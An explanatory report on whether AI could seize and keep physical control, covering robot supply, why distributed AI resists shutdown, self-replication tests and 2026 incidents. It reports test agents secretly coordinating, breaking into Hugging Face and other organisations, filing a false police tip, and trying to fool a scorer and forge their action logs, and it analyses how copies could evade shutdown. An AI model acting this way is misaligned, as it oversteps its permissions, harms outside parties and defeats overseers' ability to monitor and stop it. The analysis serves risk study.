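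Denain and Rivière then suppose that humanoids suddenly become able to do most manual work and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would need new factories, which take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. They would also need more reducers, the gears that let a small fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. A simple humanoid uses about six reducers of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind a year and 2 million of the second, so a year's output of either would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids, even if nobody else bought any. Robots with skilful hands might need three times as many reducers or more.

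They expect suppliers to expand. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. These figures assume that people run the factories. Robots that help build other robots could speed up production, but only once there are many capable ones.

There is some precedent for the output of one product doubling every year in an emergency. American production of fighter planes grew about 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. But the aircraft makers could take over car factories and hire workers from other industries. A self-copying economy has no other industries to draw on, so it must also double its mines, power stations and gear factories, and nobody has seen a whole economy do that in a year.

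How long the robots last also matters. If each humanoid works for five years, production of 3 million a year keeps 15 million at work. Lee imagines a humanoid that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If nobody repaired such robots, the same production would keep fewer than 60,000 at work. Robots don't need to sleep, so each might replace several people, but 60,000 still could not replace the tens of millions of people who, by Cotra's guess, sustain AI today.

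Cotra thinks that robots lack good minds more than good bodies, and that progress in AI will fix this. In January 2026 she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population was more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%, and his middle estimate is 50 years. Six years ago, the wheeled lunch-delivery robots made by a company called Starship seemed to him to work perfectly well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

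Lee and Cotra agree on much of what would change their minds. Lee would move towards Cotra's view if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even ones with poor hands, since people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would move towards his if robots stopped taking over tasks in the production of chips and power. The numbers fit Lee's view better at present, since most humanoids do very little. But his argument is about how long things usually take, and Cotra expects AI to shorten that time, so a few years of slow progress with weaker AI can't settle whether she is right.

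She also thinks a very intelligent AI might skip humanoids and design tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects it would take decades. There is much less evidence about such machines than about robots, because nobody has built one.

### Causing a disaster, taking control and keeping it

The dependence argument is strongest against the claim that an AI could kill everyone. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes a study that he and others carried out at RAND, an American research institute. The study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considered nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. It concluded that an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that do the harm, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and be able to keep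 running without people to maintain it.

The last requirement follows from how hard it is to kill everybody. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, scattered around the world. An AI that wanted to kill the survivors would have to find them while nobody was delivering fuel to its power stations. Heating the planet would be harder to escape. The Sociable quotes the study as finding that mass-produced greenhouse gases could pose "a true extinction threat", although the researchers couldn't say how AI would be instrumental in this.

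An AI would need much less to cause a disaster short of extinction. It might shut down hospitals and water supplies, or help a terrorist make a disease, without owning any machines. It might badly damage itself in the process, but that would not reduce the harm to the victims.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study examines the wrong route to extinction. An AI could take control first and decide later what to do with people. It might order one part of the population to kill another, as human governments have done with very simple technology. It would have no reason to hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

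Much of this argument is convincing. An AI would need far less to seize power than to survive without people, and Cotra, who takes extinction very seriously, also thinks an AI could plausibly rule the world while still depending on people for important physical work. The argument is weaker in assuming that this control would last. A ruler who relies on tens of millions of workers can lose power if enough of them stop working at once, and an AI would have to prevent that until it could replace them.

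Cotra therefore wants researchers to measure how many people AI depends on and to track that number as it falls. While the number is in the tens of millions, an AI would need the cooperation of whole populations, including many people who had never agreed to help it. If the number fell to a thousand, the AI could manage with a small group of willing or frightened helpers, and a strike by everyone else would not shut it down.

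## Whether an AI running on many machines can be switched off

Switching off a dangerous AI's computers would stop it more quickly than a strike by the people who maintain it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump's version of the idea: "We'll have a little gear. Boom. 'I really don't like that robot.'" The robot he was picturing has one body and one power supply, but the strongest AI systems run on many computers at once, so they have no single power supply to cut.

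Lê Nguyên Hoang gives a similar reply to "just unplug it" in *A rant against robots*. He accepts that someone who can reach a robot's plug could probably pull it, unless the robot is skilful enough to stop them. But he doubts that even Google's chief executive could interrupt its search engine or YouTube's recommendations. To stop Bitcoin, he says, you would essentially have to unplug the whole internet.

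Google would be easier to switch off than Bitcoin because it controls the machines that run its search engine and can send them all the same command. Facebook even switched itself off by accident in October 2021, when a faulty command during maintenance cut its data centres off from the internet. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours. Bitcoin runs on computers that belong to many thousands of people, and nobody can give orders to all of them. When China banned Bitcoin mining (the computing that keeps the currency's records) in 2021, the network lost roughly half its computing power but kept working, and it recovered within months.

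The number of machines matters less than who controls them. A commenter under Hoang's post objected that the Go-playing program AlphaGo ran on a particular computer with an off switch, and that a new AI would start out in the same position. Another reader replied that the version that first beat a professional player ran on several computers, and only a later version won with one. AlphaGo's developer controlled the computers in both cases, so the objection seems right about where an AI starts. The harder question is what happens if an AI escapes its developer's control.

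### Spare copies and lying machines

Engineers use redundancy, meaning spare parts or copies, so that one failure doesn't stop the whole system. Hoang says that Bitcoin has a stronger property, Byzantine fault tolerance. A system with this property keeps working even if some of its machines are faulty or controlled by an enemy and send false or contradictory messages. Hoang expects a superhuman AI to make sure that it has this property too.

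Suppose three computers must agree on whether to make a payment. The first sends the second a message to pay, but the third reports that the first sent it a message not to. The second computer can't tell which of the others sent a false message. A fourth, honest computer would let the honest ones compare messages and outvote the dishonest one. According to a standard result from around 1980, the group needs more than three times as many machines as it has dishonest ones, unless their messages carry unforgeable signatures. A group of 100 can therefore tolerate up to 33 dishonest machines. Bitcoin uses a different method, which works as long as honest participants have most of the computing power.

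Redundancy does more than Byzantine fault tolerance to keep an AI from being switched off. Copies of an AI don't have to agree on anything to keep running, so shutting down 99 of them doesn't stop the hundredth. Byzantine fault tolerance would help the AI if people took over some copies and used them to mislead the rest.

### Six obstacles to shutting a system down

The forum essay *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system "un-unpluggable", any one of which may be enough. Its writer was responding to officials at the British Foreign Office, who had asked whether people could unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The list covers only what would get in the way of a shutdown, not whether an AI would want to avoid one.

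| Property | How it prevents shutdown | Comparison in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Flash floods |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its power or its harmful aims in time | Coups involving treachery |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | Decentralized insurgencies |
| Dependence | People need the system or want to keep it | Large banks |
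| Defence | It fights back or threatens to | Armies |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Invasive species |

Dependence differs from the other obstacles because people could stop the system but choose not to. The essay predicts that dependence will cause trouble first, and suggests that emotional attachment may matter as much as money. OpenAI, for example, gave in to users who wanted GPT-4o back and restored it for paying customers.

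Companies may also be unwilling to switch off a source of income. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* claims that companies have observed AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and found reasons to dismiss each incident. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, supports the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require companies to be able to suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The bill would address some of the technical obstacles, but somebody would still have to decide to shut a model down.

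Deciding to shut down an AI system is harder if the harms and benefits fall on different people. A hospital that runs on the system would suffer at once, while everyone would benefit from a lower chance of disaster. The essay compares this to climate change, where people disagree about who should give up what even though the danger is fairly clear. A commenter thinks people might come to find shutdown unthinkable even if they all agreed that the systems had a 1% chance of contributing to human extinction.

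### Finding every copy

Suppose an AI has made n copies of itself, and searchers find each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they find every copy is pⁿ. If p is 0.99, that chance is 90% for 10 copies, 37% for 100, and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000.

A shutdown could fail if it missed a single copy. If that copy replicated and the total doubled every day, there would be 128 copies after a week. The forum post *You can’t just unplug superintelligence* compares this to computer worms such as Conficker and WannaCry, which kept spreading even though people unplugged machines.

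The Conficker worm is a better example than WannaCry of software that is hard to switch off, since it was still on many computers years after it appeared. A security researcher largely stopped the WannaCry outbreak in May 2017 by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading. But worms are small programs that run on ordinary computers, while a leading AI model needs expensive chips, so people searching for copies of it would have a better idea of where to look.

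This is a reason to drop the assumption that searchers find each copy independently. Suppose they work from a list of sites with suitable chips. There is a 90% chance that the list is complete, in which case they find every copy, and a 10% chance that it has gaps, in which case they find each copy with probability 0.9. The chance of finding any particular copy is still 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, but the chance of finding all 100 rises from 37% to about 90%. However, a failed search now misses about ten copies, whereas in the original example it would usually miss only one or two.

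A second search for copies of an AI may miss the same ones as the first if it works the same way. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its AI monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught eight all ten times. If each test had been an independent coin toss, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten.

### How many chips a copy needs

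Leading developers mostly keep the size of their models secret, but some companies publish theirs. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters (another word for weights). At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight chips could barely hold the model, and sixteen would leave room for long tasks. The largest models whose sizes are secret may need more.

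Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, and only a few companies have sites that large. This makes it easier to stop the training of new models, and to stop an AI that depends on running a vast number of copies. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies, so his 300 million copies would need about 30 million of these chips. The chips alone would draw about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but nobody could hide an operation that large.

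A single copy, however, could run on eight or sixteen chips, which fit in a cabinet, and Nvidia has sold millions of comparable chips. Many are in the data centres of cloud companies, which keep records of who rents them, but a copy could rent chips under a false name or run on a hacked machine. The concentration of chips in large data centres therefore protects people much better against an enormous workforce of AIs than against one surviving copy waiting for a chance to spread.

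The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that chips should run only with a valid licence. If nearly all advanced chips worked this way, the authorities could cut off a hidden copy of an AI without finding it. The think tank says that the current technology would first need better protection against tampering, and that countries would have to coordinate. Even then, millions of older chips would remain in use.

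### Whether an AI could spread by itself

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured some of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. On the 11 tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

AISI thought those models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its tests are simplified and measure parts of the task, and AISI doesn't claim that a model that passed them all could do the whole task. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate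 spontaneously.

An AI that has to complete several stages must succeed at all of them, so its chances at each one have to be multiplied together, as they do for the people searching for its copies. With a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. With a 95% chance at each, it would do so 81% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since the stages aren't equally hard and an AI could try again after a failure. But they suggest that the ability to spread could go from rare to common fairly quickly, and AISI's results are already more than a year old.

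Some models don't need the ability to copy themselves, because people copy them. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the company can't later repair or withdraw those copies. Getting rid of the model would mean persuading or forcing everyone who had kept a copy to delete it. Such models already have no single off switch, although the people who run each copy can still turn it off.

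### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways the United States could respond to an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. Each might work globally, and the US could begin any of them quickly on its own.

The most destructive way to switch off an AI running on many machines is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics, but the pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, and metal walls without windows reduce it tenfold, so the explosions might cripple the power grid while leaving many chips intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the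 explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks could be attempted in several ways.

- The government could make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic. It would need control of nearly all of them, and most are probably outside the United States.
- It could shut down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which turns web addresses into numbers. Nine of the 12 organizations that run them have their headquarters in the US. But other computers keep copies of these records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
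- It could disconnect the places where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest meeting points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 meeting points and hundreds of cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Shutting down the internet would seriously harm hospitals, banks and power companies. It would also leave the AI's copies in place, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

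The remaining option is to use AI against AI. One kind of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could get. But the hunter might be too weak to win if people kept it under tight control, and might become a second problem if they didn't. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, though nobody has built them for this purpose.

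Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. This is a strong argument against waiting until an AI has spread everywhere, but it is less relevant to whether people could stop one earlier. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no AI can do now. He also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says these would probably be better wherever the authorities could identify the target.

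### Recalling a fleet of robots

Robots can't be copied by sending a file, so each one that people disable leaves one fewer. Disabling 99 out of 100 dangerous robots would nearly remove the threat, whereas deleting 99 out of 100 copies of a self-copying program might delay it by only a week, because the remaining copy could replace the rest. Robots are also easier to see, and most run out of power within hours if they can't recharge.

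Alt and colleagues point out, however, that shutting down a fleet may require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. If a company sent out 1,000 technicians to disable a million household robots in person, and each disabled ten a day, the work would take 100 days. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could replace a faulty version within hours.

A permanent network connection would make a robot fleet much easier to correct. In December 2023 Tesla handled a recall of about 2 million cars mainly by sending them new software. But Alt and colleagues warn that such connections create security and privacy risks. Someone who broke into the company's update system might block the order to stop. Robots without a connection avoid this danger, but someone has to go and find them to switch them off.

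Whether software or robots are harder to stop depends mostly on who controls the computers running the software. If an AI runs only on its developer's servers and the developer is willing to act, it is easier to stop than a million robots in people's homes. If copies are running on strangers' computers and can make more of themselves, the software is harder to stop than the robots, especially if each copy needs only a few chips. Smaller, more efficient models would be even harder to stop, because copies could run undetected on more computers.

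Robots could also protect the software. As long as people can walk up to a data centre, cutting its power is an easy and precise way to stop an AI running there. If the AI controlled armed robots that guarded the site, the authorities might have to fight their way in or bomb it.

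## What incidents and weapons up to 2026 show

Evidence for the networked-software picture would be AI systems doing harm through computers alone, against the wishes of the people who run them. The strongest case would be a system that hurt many people or kept running after its owner tried to stop it. What counts as evidence for the armed-machine picture depends on what someone fears. Deaths from drones under ordinary military orders count for someone who fears misuse, but someone who fears machines escaping human control would need cases of weapons attacking people whom nobody had chosen.

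### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied a longer technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from advanced AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

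The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to break in and bring back a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could do at their most capable. It ran each agent on an isolated virtual computer, where the agent was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with the others. Some of the 898 tasks are unintentionally impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

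However, the agents could all install software from the same library, and they found that they could create folders in it. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used a folder's name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages this way. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents that received them passed parts on. Others recruited agents with little computing budget left, persuading them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would teach the group something. The group wasn't especially orderly, and OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another had ignored requests to pause and was blocking its work.

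On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and most of the others stopped their own work to help. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. In total, about 700 agents took part. Roughly 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is sold to the public. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

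### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to calculate the right flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, and an agent could have received full marks by simply submitting its flag.

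The two accounts differ on why this led the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI says one main reason was that they were cheating by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, since many were already sure their tasks had no solution. Neither account suggests that they were trying to damage the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

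So these agents had no Skynet-like hostility to people, but they knowingly went beyond their task. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then put the goal first. At least one other judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. People who worry about an AI takeover have long predicted something like this, arguing that access and resources help with almost any goal. The incident gives the prediction some support, since the goal here was only a test score. However, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, so the behaviour may come more from that training than from anything capable AI systems have in common.

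Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of copies assumes that the copies would cooperate, and in this incident hundreds did so without anyone arranging it. They had an unusually good reason to cooperate, because they all faced the same kind of test and any trick that beat it would help them all. Copies working for rival companies might have no such reason. The agents also shared the mistake of trying to beat a check that did not exist, much as the AI Village agents shared a mistake about their imaginary mailing list.

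At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. Judging by their reasoning, they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, though a good enough forgery would have misled a human investigator too.

### How it ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that had done the most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI.

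Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to an earlier test in which agents were already using the software library as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, heavy use by the agents crashed the library. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the messages, and restarted the tests. The next alert that led to action came on 19 July. By the end of that day, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

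OpenAI could then switch the agents off because their model ran on its own servers. Even there, finding every version took time. It had reportedly shut down everything that used that family of models by 23 July, but it later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

### Other agents that went out of bounds

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The company later disclosed a fourth case.

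This happened partly because a faulty setup connected the tests to the real internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes one model that reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. In a third case, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the model worked out that it had reached a real target and stopped by itself. Mistaking a real company for a practice target is a different failure from the one in OpenAI's case, where agents recognized that they were attacking an outside company.

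In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident during testing. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unapproved action against real people or organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted in Willison (2026).

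By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a minor case in which agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki to leave each other links. A more serious case is under forensic investigation in Australia, where an agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026).

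An Anthropic disclosure in October better fits the argument that software can act through people. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* that the company's agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. A tip like that could bring armed officers to somebody's door, and it takes no skill at persuasion because responding to tips is part of police work.

Later that month about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. Their instructions were never to stop or give up. In three hours they sent more than 36,000 requests to a decoy Epoch AI had set up, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

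Like many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, these had an impossible task and a strong push to continue. A fairly ordinary remedy might therefore be to let agents report that a task can't be done and to reward them for saying so. This would not help in every case. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI isn't sure why the agent wrote them, but suspects a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

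### Who picks a drone's target

Drones have killed far more people than any of these agents. United Nations monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones in the war in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025. Drones have killed many more soldiers. A senior Ukrainian lawmaker told *The New York Times* in March 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides.

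Pilots steer most of these drones into their targets using video from the drones' cameras, so the drones are not autonomous weapons. Because jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, some drones carry software that can take over the steering. The pilot still chooses the target, marking a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on course towards it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in March 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

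Claims of greater autonomy are common and hard to check. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Kargu-2 drones used in Libya in 2020 had been programmed to attack without a link to an operator. Many newspapers took this to be the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The panel did not establish that one of the drones had killed anyone while acting alone, and the drone's Turkish manufacturer said that it could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The components Ukraine examined can show that the drone carried a powerful computer, but not whether a person had approved a particular target.

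A drone that has chosen its own target looks the same from the ground as one whose pilot marked the target before losing contact, and the explosion usually destroys the evidence. Manufacturers also have a reason to exaggerate their drones' autonomy to buyers, and armies have a reason to accuse their enemies of using autonomous weapons. So autonomous attacks on people may well have happened in Ukraine, but nobody outside the armies can say how many.

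The evidence is better for older, simpler weapons. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source without human approval. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as enemy missiles. A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Although neither case involved modern AI, both fit the worry about machines choosing the wrong target.

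### Ground robots and accidents

Armed ground robots are a much smaller part of the fighting. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only drones and ground robots. People steered the machines remotely. Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies, lay mines or bring back the wounded. The US Army tested a robot dog with an AI-assisted rifle in the Middle East in 2024, and Chinese soldiers showed one with a rifle at an exercise in Cambodia the same year. The test and the exercise show armies are interested in such weapons, but they are weak evidence of what the robots could do in battle.

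AI-controlled machines have also killed people by accident, and the best-documented cases involve cars. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. The backup driver had been looking at a phone. In 2024 US regulators reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role.

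These deaths support Perlo and colleagues' worry about accidents more than they support a fear of armed robots. They are also incomplete evidence of danger, because human drivers kill people too. Self-driving cars that sometimes kill could still save lives overall if they replaced worse drivers.

### Software that recommends people to strike

Some military software has no body but is used to help select people to kill. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and, early in the war, marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They also said an officer often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli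 army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

If the officers' figures are right, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 of the people on the list. At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Investigating each person properly would have taken even a large staff far longer.

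Lavender is disembodied AI by the definitions used here, since it produces only data. People used aircraft and bombs to do the killing. The case therefore supports Lê Nguyên Hoang's claim that power lies in information, though the harm was as physical as that of any drone attack. It also makes the phrase "under human command" less reassuring, because an officer who has 20 seconds and no independent information is formally in command but probably doesn't catch many of the software's mistakes.

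### The cases compared

| | Software agents acting without permission | Armed drones and ground robots | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | None reported in the incidents above | Very many soldiers and hundreds of civilians in Ukraine | Possibly many, but nobody can say how many the software caused |
| **Intent** | Agents were mostly trying to complete a task | People meant to kill | People meant to kill militants |
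| **Human command** | Nobody ordered the unauthorized actions | A person usually picks the target | A person approves, perhaps within seconds |
| **Reach** | More than 100 organizations notified by OpenAI alone | Usually tens of kilometres at most for small drones | Wherever the army can strike |
| **Reversibility** | Companies can replace credentials and rebuild systems, but can't recall leaked data | Deaths and many injuries are permanent | Deaths and many injuries are permanent |

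The armed machines have clearly done more harm so far, partly because armies build them to kill. The deaths mostly show that the machines work as intended, whereas nobody built OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The drones will reasonably matter more to people who worry mainly about what humans do with weapons, and the agents to people who worry about AI that its owners can't control.

The war in Ukraine partly supports Stuart Russell's argument about small armed machines, because it shows that cheap drones can kill on a large scale. But Russell warned that a few people could control a million weapons, and in Ukraine each drone in the air still generally needs its own pilot. Software that guides a drone through its last few hundred metres makes pilots more effective but doesn't replace them. The change to watch for would be one person sending out hundreds of drones that find their own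 targets.

The incidents with software agents don't test the combination of network and armed machines that makes Skynet dangerous, because none of them involved agents taking over weapons. The agents got into other companies' systems, but they depended on computers that OpenAI or another organization owned and could turn off. Russell said at a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, though so far only in cyberspace. He thought they could easily happen in financial markets too.

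### What the public doesn't hear about

Most of what is known about the software incidents comes from the companies involved. Anthropic's three break-ins went undetected until OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and agreed on the questions with them. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the gaps they point out. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of it. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

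The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted about 340 loss-of-control incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day. A list by Manifold, a company that sells AI security, described in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, has 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The two clearly use different standards, and a rise in either count could mean more incidents or just more people looking. Manifold also found that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident and fully explained the cause in less than a quarter of cases.

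Companies that operate robots can also be selective about what they disclose. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. Armies are even more secretive and rarely publish records of which targets their software chose.

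The test conditions may make the agents look more dangerous than ordinary AI products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses that the models in its July incidents and in AISI's were deliberately run without cyber safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. This is a good reason not to expect the same behavior from an office assistant. The outlook for the technology as a whole is less reassuring, because OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and people who run those models can leave the safeguards off.

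Even a complete list of incidents might be a poor guide to catastrophes. Suppose none of Manifold's 59 incidents killed anyone. If each incident had a 5% chance of being deadly, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 59 would cause a death. So the list couldn't rule out that one incident in twenty is deadly, and it would be even weaker evidence about more capable future agents.

Small accidents can also have different causes from large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken comfort in a low rate of minor injuries. That rate depended on accidents such as falls and cuts, and gave little warning of the pressure building up in the equipment. Similarly, a rise or fall in the number of petty incidents with AI agents would not prove that a takeover had become more or less likely.

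Cotra, giving her personal view after the investigation, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. She could be right if more capable agents learn to hide what they do, because people would then see fewer incidents as the danger grew. But in the incidents after July, people were still catching agents, sometimes within hours.

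## Whether comparing AI risk to The Terminator informs or misleads people

*The Terminator* is about machines trying to wipe out humanity, yet many people who fear that AI could do this dislike the comparison. They say it gives a false idea of the danger and makes the subject sound absurd.

Kelsey Piper makes both complaints in the podcast that skluug quotes. She sums up this kind of story as one where robots come to hate humanity and arrive with guns, and only a time traveller can stop them.

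skluug also quotes a 2018 conversation between Yudkowsky and the writer and podcaster Sam Harris. Harris described the idea that AI would spontaneously turn malicious as a "cartoon fear". He accepted that events could somehow lead to armies of hostile robots, but his concern was about AI whose goals differ from ours. Yudkowsky said that people on every side were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. Nobody sensible, in his view, expects computers to start wishing people ill without a cause.

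The films can also obscure the fact that an AI can be dangerous without being conscious, because Skynet attacks soon after it becomes "self aware". The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers did the same harm whether or not they were aware of anything.

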